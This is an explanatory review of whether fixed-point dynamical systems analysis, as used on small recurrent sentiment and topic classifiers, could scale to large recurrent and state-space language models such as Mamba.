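# Whether dynamical systems analysis scales to large recurrent and state-space language models

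## How fixed-point analysis works and what it would mean for it to scale

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the items so far. In text, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a purely recurrent network, an early token can affect a later prediction only through the hidden state. Dynamical systems analysis studies where this state comes to rest, where it drifts slowly, and how it moves when disturbed. Since the early 2010s, researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have used this approach to work out how small recurrent networks do their tasks.

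Most large language models are transformers, which keep the whole context available. Recurrent designs have returned as an alternative that needs less compute. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) trained recurrent language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported that they matched transformers about twice their size. These models carry a state of fixed size, so in principle fixed-point analysis applies to them, but whether it still yields an explanation in models this large is a separate question.

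### The network as an update map

A recurrent network applies one rule over and over:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous token, and $F$ is the update map, which stays the same at every token once training ends. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) uses the same form for discrete-time recurrent models in general, with a second function that computes the output from the state.

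If we hold the input at a constant value $x$ and apply the map $F$ repeatedly, the state may settle, cycle forever, or wander. A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged, so $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. It is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable if they move away. A saddle attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others. A slow point, or approximate fixed point, is a state that the map changes so little that it is effectively fixed over the length of a document.

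These points are useful because, near one, even a complicated $F$ behaves almost like multiplication by a matrix. Mathematicians can solve such linear systems completely, which is not true of nonlinear systems in general.

### Finding the points

The standard procedure comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They wrote it for networks that run in continuous time and remarked that discrete ones present "no difficulties". The discrete version measures how far a state moves in one update:

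$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, x)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of entries in the state. This is the form that Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used with the input set to zero. A fixed point has $q = 0$, and a slow point has a small $q$.

The search runs as follows.

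1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and record the states it passes through.
2. Pick several hundred of those states at random as starting points. The starts matter because $q$ has many valleys, and one descent finds only one of them.
3. From each start, hold the weights and the input constant and adjust $h$ by gradient-based optimization until $q$ stops falling or drops below a chosen cutoff.
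4. Keep the states with small $q$ and merge duplicates. A common cutoff is $10^{-8}$.

Running the network until it settles is easier but finds only stable points, and running it backwards finds only points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which played a large part in how Sussillo and Barak's networks computed.

The method has barely changed. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies it, with the same $10^{-8}$ cutoff, to recurrent networks that sort user requests into seven classes.

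### From a point to a time constant

At each point the analyst computes two matrices of derivatives. The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ gives the change in the next state for a small change in the current state, and the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives the change in the next state for a small change in the input. Near a fixed point $h^*$ found at zero input, with $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$, the network then obeys approximately

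$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

An eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. (A complex eigenvalue adds rotation.) After $t$ tokens a push of size 1 along that direction has size $|\lambda|^t$. Setting this equal to the exponential decay $e^{-t/\tau}$ gives the time constant

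$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

which is the number of tokens over which the push shrinks by a factor $e$, to about 37 percent. An eigenvalue of size above 1 means growth instead, and the point is then unstable along that direction.

The linear form also separates the contributions of individual tokens. A token $x$ that the network read $k$ steps ago contributes

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \, \ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$$

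to the current state. The number $\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$ measures how strongly the token pushes on mode $a$; the factor $\lambda_a^k$ is what remains after $k$ steps; and $r_a$ is the direction in which the remainder lies. The vectors $\ell_a$ and $r_a$ are the left and right eigenvectors. They coincide for a symmetric matrix, but the Jacobian of a trained network is rarely symmetric, so the direction that picks up an input can differ from the direction that stores it.

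### A two-unit example

Take a network with two units, no input, and the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1}), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7495 & 0.2495 \\ 0.2495 & 0.7495 \end{pmatrix}$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. The state $(0,0)$ maps to itself, so it is a fixed point. Because tanh has slope 1 at zero, the Jacobian there is $W$.

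When the two units hold equal values, $W$ multiplies both by $0.7495 + 0.2495 = 0.999$. When they hold opposite values, it multiplies both by $0.7495 - 0.2495 = 0.5$. These two eigenvalues have time constants of $1/|\ln 0.999| \approx 1{,}000$ tokens and $1/|\ln 0.5| \approx 1.4$ tokens.

Suppose something pushes the first unit to 0.1 and leaves the second at 0. The state $(0.1, 0)$ is the sum of an equal part $(0.05, 0.05)$ and an opposite part $(0.05, -0.05)$. Ten tokens later, the equal part retains 99 percent of its size and the opposite part a thousandth, so the state is close to $(0.0495, 0.0495)$. The size of the push can still be recovered from the state, but not which unit received it. The slow direction can hold a quantity for the length of a long document, while the fast direction can hold one for only two or three tokens. The memory is spread across both units, so inspecting them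 one at a time would miss the mechanism.

The toy model also shows how small errors in the linear approximation accumulate. Over a single token, the linear prediction misses the true next state by less than 0.2 percent. After 1,000 tokens, it predicts a value of about 0.018 for each unit, while the actual tanh map gives about 0.014, roughly a quarter lower. The gap grows because the curvature of tanh, which the linear approximation ignores, slightly reduces the state at every step.

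The results are also sensitive to the cutoff. Zero is the only true fixed point here, but with a cutoff of $10^{-8}$, every state whose two units share a value between about −0.05 and 0.05 counts as a slow point. A cutoff of $10^{-6}$ widens this range to about ±0.14, and $10^{-10}$ narrows it to about ±0.01. The slow time constant is about 290 tokens at 0.05, compared with about 1,000 at zero, so the estimate of the network's memory depends somewhat on where the analyst linearizes.

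### What it explained, and what critics object to

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three small tasks.

The first was a three-bit memory, in which brief pulses on three input lines set three output bits, and each bit had to hold until the next pulse on its own line. In a network of 1,000 units, 600 starting states led to 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and "no obvious utility". To check that the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak raised the strength of one input pulse in small steps from zero to its normal size. The state came closer to a saddle with each step until the pulse was strong enough to move it to the new memory.

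The second network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only under the input for that frequency, and the linearized system at that point rotated at very nearly the target frequency. The third, with 100 units, output the average of the last two pulses, using a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with one dimension per stored value.

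They called the tasks "intentionally simple" and left open whether the technique would help with higher-dimensional problems. It did work on text at modest size. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it to find a line attractor (a line of slow points) in networks that classify reviews.

Some objections apply to networks of any size. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that analysts choose the slow-point cutoff subjectively, and that linear approximations hold near true fixed points but not near slow ones. The two-unit network supports the first objection, but the second seems too strong. Sussillo and Barak argued that a linear approximation works around a slow point wherever the linear term outweighs both the leftover drift and the quadratic term, which an analyst can check numerically. They also tested the approximation by replacing the averaging network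 with a succession of linear systems, each based on the nearest slow point. For pulses between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for shifting the older value along. The approximation was usable, though clearly less accurate for the older value.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, note that fixed-point analysis is usually justified by the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearization. The theorem requires that no eigenvalue of the linearization have size exactly 1. Long memory needs eigenvalues with size as close to 1 as possible, so the guarantee is weakest in the directions of most interest. Smith and colleagues add that this has not caused major trouble in practice.

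### Three kinds of network

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, carries two vectors from token to token: a cell vector $c_t$ and an output vector $h_t$. In the form now standard,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$, input gate $i_t$ and output gate $o_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and each has the form $\sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$ with its own weights, $\sigma$ being a function that squashes any number into that range. A forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 pass the cell value through untouched, so slow directions are easy to build. For the analysis the hidden state is the pair $(c_t, h_t)$, and the gates depend on that state as well as on the input. The map is therefore thoroughly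 nonlinear and the search for fixed points is unavoidable.

In a linear recurrent layer the nonlinearity moves out of the recurrence altogether. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, found that deleting the tanh from the recurrent layers of a six-layer network raised accuracy on most tasks of a long-sequence benchmark, for example from 43.9 to 50.4 percent on nested list operations. Their linear recurrent unit (LRU) computes

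$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + e^{\gamma} \odot (B x_t), \qquad \lambda_j = e^{-e^{\nu_j} + i\theta_j}$$

with $\Lambda$ a diagonal matrix of complex eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, $B$ a matrix that feeds in the input, and $\gamma$ a vector that scales it. Training adjusts $\nu_j$ and $\theta_j$ directly, and the double exponential keeps every $|\lambda_j|$ below 1. The time constant of direction $j$ is simply $e^{-\nu_j}$, so anyone can read it off the weights. The Jacobian of the layer with respect to its own state is $\Lambda$ everywhere. What remains nonlinear is the stack: between the recurrent layers sit nonlinear blocks that act on each token separately. This layout, linear in time and nonlinear in depth, is that of the state-space model (SSM) generally.

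A selective SSM lets the input change the recurrence. In Mamba, the model of Gu and Dao,

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$$

where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix and the step size $\Delta_t$ is a positive number that the layer computes from its current input. A large step size wipes the old state and admits the new input; a small one keeps the state and ignores the input. Take an entry of $A$ equal to −1. A step size of 0.001 then gives a decay factor of 0.999 and a step size of 0.69 gives 0.5, the two eigenvalues of the toy network, except that here a single direction can switch between them from one token to the next. In the simplest case, Gu and Dao show, the update reduces to $h_t = (1 - g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$ with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, much like the gates of an LSTM. The difference is that $g_t$ depends on the layer's input and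 not on its previous state, so each layer remains linear in its own state once the inputs are given. There is a lot of that state, though: a vector for every channel of the layer, where an LSTM cell has one number.

### When the input never holds still

All three systems are driven by input, but the procedure above holds the input constant. That was harmless for the three-bit memory, whose input is mostly zero between pulses. Text has no such pauses, and every token defines a new map with its own fixed points.

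Fixed-point analysis can still work when the fixed point moves. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, here an image classifier with a recurrent core, whose fixed point shifts at every internal step. The state follows the shifting points almost exactly one update behind because it forgets very fast. The largest eigenvalue at these points has a median size of 0.15, which gives a time constant of about half a step. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.999, the state would cover only a thousandth of the distance to the current fixed point at each token. So for long memory in text, the fixed point under any one token reveals little about where the state is, and the eigenvectors and the push from each token explain most of its behavior. An untrained version of the machine also had attracting fixed points, with a median eigenvalue size of 0.05, so the attraction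 came from the architecture rather than from training.

### Four questions about scale

The literature has no agreed standard for when this kind of analysis has scaled. The following sections use these four questions as a provisional standard for comparing models, though the evidence is better for some questions than for others.

A search for slow points may miss important ones in a large language model. Sussillo and Barak's search worked on a network of 1,000 units, but random starting points don't guarantee finding every point that matters, and more dimensions leave more room to miss one. The points may also lie away from the states the network visits. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) derived where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a random chaotic network, and found them in a separate shell of the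 state space from the one the activity occupies. Trained language models are not random networks, so this result may not apply to them.

Smith and colleagues observe that linear approximations around fixed points accumulate so much error over many steps that earlier work resorted to predicting one step at a time. They also point out that the standard method doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a given state. They instead train the network together with a second network that proposes the fixed points. On a three-bit memory task, this approach simulated whole trajectories with much less error. The second network has to be present during training, however, so the approach can't be used on a language model that has already been trained.

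A fixed-point analysis should be judged by how much of the network's behavior it explains. For the three-bit memory, the fixed points explain the whole task. A language model does thousands of things, and a slow direction that tracks one of them may be irrelevant to the rest. The fair way to measure coverage is to replace the model with the simplified account and see how much of its performance remains, or to remove the direction and see how much is lost. A correlation between a direction and some property of the text is weaker evidence.

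For fixed-point analysis to scale, its description of a model must be short enough for a person to check. Three bits gave eight stable points. Twenty independent bits would give more than a million, too many for anyone to read through, although "twenty independent switches" describes them completely. The points therefore need to fall into a pattern that someone can state in a few lines and then test. Circuit analysis, which tries to explain a behavior through the components and connections that produce it, has also struggled to keep its descriptions short for larger models.

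## Text classifiers that add up evidence

Deciding whether a review is positive or negative is about the simplest useful task for a network that reads text. The network produces one score after reading the whole review, so it only has to remember what affects that score. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs), update gate RNNs, and vanilla RNNs on this task. The GRU and update gate RNN are simpler gated designs that carry one vector instead of the LSTM's two, and the vanilla RNN has no gates. The researchers trained a separate network for each pairing of architecture and dataset, using 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and the 11,855 film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

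### A line of slow points

The activity of the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews shows no obvious pattern when plotted unit by unit. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, showed that two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the hidden state over 1,000 test reviews. The states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more. The trained network's state, plotted along the top two directions, began near the middle and moved in small steps towards one end for a positive review and towards the other for a negative one. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" moved it, while neutral words hardly did.

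This is how a line attractor would behave, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked whether the network had one. They started it from states it had visited during testing, fed it zero input, and found that it almost stopped moving within a few steps. A search for slow points with a cutoff of $10^{-8}$ then found about 500, spread along a curve that was close to one-dimensional. The curve ran in the same direction as the readout vector, the set of weights that turns the hidden state into the output score, so the state's position along the curve reflects the network's score for the review so far. Other cutoffs gave similar results, which somewhat weakens the objection that analysts choose the cutoff subjectively.

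Text never supplies a zero input, but slow points at zero input probably still matter in these networks. The average word vector lies within 0.008 of zero, and linearizing around the average instead of zero did not change the results. Most words are also close to neutral for this task, so the map under a typical word is probably close to the map at zero. This need not hold for a task in which every word affects the answer.

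Nearly all the eigenvalues at the slow points had magnitudes well below 1. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review is about 175 words long. After 175 tokens, a direction with a time constant of 1,000 retains 84 percent of an input's initial effect, and one with a time constant of 100 retains 17 percent. Only the slowest direction can therefore keep evidence from the opening sentence mostly intact until the end of a review.

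### How a word moves the state

With the slowest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ close to 1, the decay factor in the linearized network drops out, and a word $x$ changes the final state by about

$$r_1 \, \ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$$

wherever in the review it occurs. The vector $J^{\text{inp}} x$ is the immediate push from the word. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words gave only a small push. The lasting part of the push, $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$, came out near zero for neutral words and large, with opposite signs, for positive and negative ones. This held at every slow point along the line. The right eigenvector $r_1$, the direction of storage, pointed along the line. A word like "delicious" therefore slides the state to a neighboring slow point, where it stays until the next informative word.

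Multiplying by the readout vector $w$ and adding over the $T$ words of a review gives the output score:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} (w^\top r_1)(\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x_t) + \text{constant}$$

The network gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed weight and sums the weights, regardless of word order. This is exactly the form of a bag-of-words classifier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network's main activity is "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used".

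They found this arrangement in nearly every pairing of architecture and dataset. The exception they note is the vanilla RNN on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. A referee of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' paper pointed out that points along the line differ in their time constants and in how well the linear approximation fits, and proposed using these differences to find out what contributes to performance.

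The linearized LSTM was a much worse classifier than the original. At each token, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the next state with both the full LSTM and its linearization at the nearest slow point, and the two results differed by around 10 percent of the size of the state. The state near the end of a review is the sum of many words' contributions, so a 10 percent error may well exceed what one word adds. The errors accumulated over many tokens, and the two trajectories diverged.

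They also trained a linear model directly on the reviews, and it came within about 3 percent of the LSTM's accuracy, so a linear network can do the task well. The difficulty is in approximating this particular nonlinear network. The mechanism found from the eigenvectors is right, but the approximation isn't accurate enough to reproduce the network's decisions.

### How much there was to explain

If the networks count words, a plain bag-of-words model should do about as well as they do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report the test accuracies in an appendix:

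| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB the bag of words beat all four networks, and the LSTM trailed it by 1.6 points. On Stanford Sentiment the best network led by half a point. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp, where they led by 1.7 to 2.5 points.

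The slow points provide information about the inside of the network that a bag-of-words score doesn't, because they rule out many ways the network could reach the same accuracy without counting words. But the analysis succeeded on a task where a model with one weight per word performs nearly as well as the network, and slightly better on IMDB. The method had to find a simple computation in a complicated-looking state, whereas in a language model it would have to describe a complicated computation.

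On the Yelp reviews, the GRU misclassified 4.16 percent and the bag of words 6.63 percent, so the GRU made over a third fewer errors. A line attractor that only adds can't explain this improvement. Maheswaranathan and colleagues guessed that the gated networks also handled phrases such as "not bad", but the same referee complained that they hadn't examined what the network does when it reads one.

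### Words that change other words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied this remainder in the GRU trained on Yelp. When they shuffled the words of each test review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percent, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model, while the vanilla RNN's accuracy did not fall. The gated networks' advantage over word counting therefore depends on word order.

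They began with an artificial language in which the correct scores were known. It had five words with values from −2 to 2, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the values of the next four. A GRU learned to keep the running total over random 50-word texts. The trained GRU had a line attractor, as before, and ordinary words moved its state along the line. "Extremely" pushed the state off the line for the next token, and "not" did so for the next four. While the state was off the line, a given word had a different effect on the score than it did on the line.

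In real reviews nobody knows in advance which words act like this, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them. They started from a slow point $h^*$, fed in one word, and measured how much the network's response to the following word had changed:

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*), \qquad h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$$

The state $h^{\text{mod}}$ is not a slow point, and the network soon leaves it. The explanation comes from a derivative taken at $h^{\text{mod}}$, and the slow points now serve only as a baseline. Most of the 10,000 most common words changed the response very little, but a few changed it a great deal. These included "not", "never" and "definitely", as well as less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

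After "not" or "extremely", the state left the line attractor and returned over 5 to 10 tokens. These excursions account for little of the variance, so they didn't show up in the top two principal components, which had first revealed the line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the mechanism for negation only by looking at changes in the input Jacobian. A search of a larger model could miss mechanisms in the same way if it kept only the directions of highest variance.

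Two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of the variation off the line among the states that follow modifiers. Intensifiers such as "very" lay on one side and negators on the other. The average time constants along the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so four tokens after a modifier, about 21 percent of its effect remains along the faster direction and about 39 percent along the slower one. Linguists found similar lengths when they asked people to mark how far a negation reaches. "Zero" and "five", which matter mainly directly before "stars", moved the state only along the faster direction, so their effect faded sooner.

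Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then wrote the effect as a formula:

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^\top m^p\right) A^p$$

Each $m^p$ is a direction off the line, and the number in the large brackets measures how far the state has moved along it. The fixed matrix $A^p$ sets how the response to every word changes per unit of that movement. As the state drifts back to the line, the number shrinks and the correction fades. One such term captured 83 percent of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96 percent, and three 98 percent. The correction adds to a word's usual effect instead of multiplying it, so "not" doesn't simply flip the sign of the next word's effect. This too agrees with studies of negation in human language.

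They also tested the mechanism by deleting the part of the state that lay in the modifier space at every token. The network still added up positive and negative words, but its accuracy fell by as much as it had from shuffling. Deleting a random space of the same size had a negligible effect. The modifier space was therefore necessary for one identifiable part of the computation.

Two smaller effects give extra weight to words at the start and end of a review. The GRU's learned starting state lies well away from the line, where it acts like an intensifier for the opening words. Removing this effect lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews. Words near the end count for more because a positive or negative word has an extra effect on the score that takes about 50 tokens to fade. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced this to two directions with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens.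 When they added 50 blank tokens to each review so that the extra effect could fade, the network misjudged 20 more test reviews.

To see how much of the GRU's advantage these mechanisms could supply, they built them into the bag-of-words model one at a time and trained each version on the reviews:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With emphasis at the beginning and end, using separate word weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
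| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have their own word weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers and with emphasis at the beginning and end, using separate word weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the fullest version closed about 90 percent of the gap between the plain bag of words and the GRU, and it beat the LSTM. On IMDB, it did better than the GRU but worse than the LSTM.

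The weights come from training on reviews, not from the GRU, so the table shows that mechanisms of this kind are enough to reach the GRU's accuracy. It doesn't show that the simple model makes the same mistakes or gives a particular review the same score. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB is 91.59 percent here, compared with 86.93 percent in the 2019 table. By the newer figures, the LSTM gains about two points on IMDB from something beyond counting, so the case that IMDB networks only count is weaker than the 2019 table suggests.

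The improved model has about six weights for every word in the vocabulary, compared with one in the plain bag of words. It also has 400 modifier words, each with a strength and a time constant. A person can state the idea in a few sentences, but the model has hundreds of thousands of parameters.

### One dimension fewer than the number of classes

A line attractor suits a task with two classes. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) asked what replaces it when there are more. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and update gate RNNs with 256 units (512 for the LSTM, counting its hidden and cell vectors) to sort news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic, predict star ratings, and label comments with emotions. They also used artificial languages in which each word counted as evidence for a known class.

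With three news topics, the network's states filled a flat triangle rather than the three dimensions that three separate running totals would take up. A triangular sheet of slow points lay nearby, with two slow directions within it. The corners pointed along the readout vectors of the three classes. A word like "football" moved the state towards the sports corner, but most words barely moved it.

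The reason lies in how a classifier turns scores into probabilities. The softmax function gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

where $y_i$ is the score for that class. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and changes nothing, so scores of (5, 3, 3) and (2, 0, 0) give identical predictions. Only the differences between scores matter, and $N$ scores have $N-1$ independent differences. The attractor manifold is then a simplex, the shape that continues the series of line segment, triangle and tetrahedron. In artificial languages with 2 to 10 classes, Aitken and colleagues found that $N-1$ dimensions held more than 95 percent of the variance in the hidden states. On real text they confirmed the rule for three and four classes, where it gives a triangle and a tetrahedron. The encyclopedia dataset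 has 14 categories, but they used only subsets of three and four.

The shape of the manifold depended on the type of label. For star ratings from one to five, it was a plane rather than a line, and the plane held more than 98 percent of the variance. One dimension roughly tracked whether a word was good or bad, and the other tracked how strong it was. The word "horrible" had a different effect from "poor" repeated several times, and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars rather than as no evidence. An artificial language in which words varied only from good to bad did not reproduce the plane, but one in which they also varied in intensity did.

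When a text can carry several labels, the network makes $N$ separate yes-or-no decisions, and the softmax argument no longer applies. With two emotions, "admiration" and "approval", the slow points formed a square with two slow directions. Three labels in an artificial language gave a cube. Three emotions in real comments gave roughly a plane, which Aitken and colleagues suspect came from imbalance in the data, because very few comments had more than one of the labels. For the two-emotion case, they had resampled the comments so that all four label combinations were equally common, and they report that this balancing mattered for matching the expected shape.

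They could also predict these shapes without looking inside the network, by counting how often each word occurred in each class and applying latent semantic analysis, a standard technique that finds how many independent patterns such a table of counts contains. The three-topic news data had two patterns, and in the star ratings two patterns accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation. The positions of the classes in this analysis also matched the arrangement of the networks' readout vectors. This makes the theory unusually easy to test, since researchers can work out the geometry from the training data before training a network. The networks may have been easy to interpret because, in these tasks, they reproduced structure already present in simple word counts.

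### What regularization removes

The shapes that the slow points form depend on how strongly training penalizes large weights. Aitken and colleagues added the sum of the squared weights, times a coefficient, to the loss and raised the coefficient step by step. Accuracy on star ratings mostly declined gradually, with a few sudden drops. At the first drop, the plane of slow points collapsed to a line, and at the next, the line collapsed to a single region with no slow directions. The networks with no slow directions still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues say it is unclear how.

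With four news topics, a strong penalty flattened the tetrahedron into a square. In all 30 training runs, ten for each architecture, the sports corner was diagonally opposite business (26 runs) or science and technology (4 runs), never world news. In a bag-of-words model of the same data, words that favored sports tended to count against business (a correlation of −0.81) and, less strongly, against science and technology (−0.61). A network with too few dimensions seems to merge them in the way that increases its loss least, and correlations between classes determine which way that is.

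As the penalty coefficient rose, the networks lost their sensitivity to word order first, before the penalty was strong enough to collapse the manifold. Star-rating networks trained with smaller penalties than those in the main analysis beat the bag of words and lost accuracy when the words were shuffled, and their slow points spread beyond two dimensions. The top two dimensions alone still nearly separated the five ratings, so they probably still held most of the information about the rating. But Aitken and colleagues did not study how these better networks used context. The clearest geometry comes from networks that had lost some of their ability, and the geometry of a language model trained for accuracy is likely to be messier.

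### Training a network to match its linear account

The line attractor gave a good description of the sentiment networks and a bad simulation of them. The Jacobian switching linear dynamical system of Smith and colleagues tries to close this gap by changing how the network is trained. Its second network, the expansion network $E$, has two layers and picks a fixed point from the current state. If $a_t$ is the state of the linear approximation and $x^*$ a constant reference input, usually zero, each step computes

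$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*)$$

The two Jacobians belong to the original recurrent network, so the approximation's only weights of its own are those of $E$. The approximation follows different linear rules near different fixed points and switches between them as the state moves.

Training minimizes four quantities together. Two are the task errors of the recurrent network and of its linear approximation. The third is how far each proposed point $e_t$ moves under one update of the real network, which pushes the proposals towards true fixed points. The fourth is the distance between the states of the two systems. In the artificial tasks, Smith and colleagues weighted the fixed-point term most heavily, at 100, compared with 10 for the distance between states and 1 to 3 for the task errors.

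They tried it on three problems, none of which involved text.

- The three-bit memory task, with a GRU of 100 units and sequences of 25 steps.
- A task in which a vanilla RNN of 128 units received two noisy signals and had to add up whichever one a separate input named, also over 25 steps.
- Recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements, where the system replaced the recurrent part of a larger model of the neural activity.

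Over ten training runs from different starting weights, the new approximation had a much lower average error than the standard method on both the two-signal task and the three-bit memory, even though the standard method had the advantage of receiving the network's true state at every step.

The system's workings were clearest in the second task, where it used a separate line attractor for each of the two signals. Along each line, one direction had an eigenvalue of 1, and its left eigenvector responded to the relevant signal but barely to the other. In the monkey data, the linear approximation had the same eigenvalues at every moment of every trial, so one linear system described the whole movement. Smith and colleagues matched four of that system's rotating patterns to those an established method finds in the same kind of activity.

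However, training this way can change the network. An ordinary GRU solves the three-bit memory with eight stable points and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU used eight marginally stable points, each with two or three eigenvalues close to 1, and had no saddles. When Smith and colleagues started the co-training from the weights of a finished ordinary GRU, that network also moved to the new solution. The solution didn't change much in the other two problems, but someone who uses the method to learn how an existing model works may still end up with an accurate linear description of a different one. Smith and colleagues suggest that a network pushed towards simpler dynamics might be more robust, though they note that testing this would take larger studies.

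They also suggest using the method to find where fixed-point analysis stops working. If a network's behavior doesn't reduce to switching between linear rules around fixed points, the approximation should fail no matter how long one trains it. Nobody in this line of work had yet run that test on a language task.

*An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) takes a different approach and analyzes the trained network without changing it. It uses Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear operator acting on functions of its state. The paper presents this as a generalization of fixed-point analysis that gives global results about a network's dynamics, whereas a linearization holds only near one point.

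### From ten classes to a whole vocabulary

Predicting the next word is formally a classification task with one class for each word in the vocabulary. None of these papers analyzed a network trained to do it, so applying the $N-1$ rule to language models is an extrapolation. The networks of Aitken and colleagues read text with a vocabulary of 32,768 word pieces. Taken literally, the rule would require a manifold of 32,767 dimensions to predict the next piece from that vocabulary. It cannot hold for a GRU with 256 units, because the network's state has only 256 dimensions and a linear readout from it can produce only 256 independent patterns of scores.

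The idea behind the rule may generalize better than the number. In every case, the manifold had about as many dimensions as there were quantities the network had to remember. A language model has to remember many things at once, such as the topic, the tense, whether a quotation is still open, and whether the subject was singular. These behave more like separate labels than competing classes, so the manifold is more likely to be a cube, with one dimension for each quantity. Such a cube would have a short description, like the twenty independent switches, but it would have far more slow directions than the one or two in a sentiment network.

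This extrapolation could fail for several reasons. Aitken and colleagues say that pure integration can't solve language modeling, although they think it may be one building block. A classifier adds up evidence towards a single output at the end of the text, whereas a language model makes a new prediction at every token, and much of the information it needs is in the last few words. Fast directions can hold that information, as they do for modifiers in sentiment networks, but an analysis of slow points will tend to miss them.

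Context may also matter much more in next-word prediction than in text classification. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo modeled 400 words, out of a vocabulary of 90,000, that changed how the GRU processed the words after them, and three correction matrices captured nearly all of the effect. In next-word prediction, almost any word can change what should follow, so the formula might need so many corrections that it would explain nothing.

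However, the data could also make the manifold smaller than the number of quantities suggests. Words that appear in similar contexts give correlated evidence, and correlations merged dimensions in the news classifiers. Imbalanced labels flattened the three-emotion manifold, and word frequencies are far more uneven than emotion labels. Word counts won't predict the manifold's size as they did for the classifiers, because they discard the word order that next-word prediction depends on.

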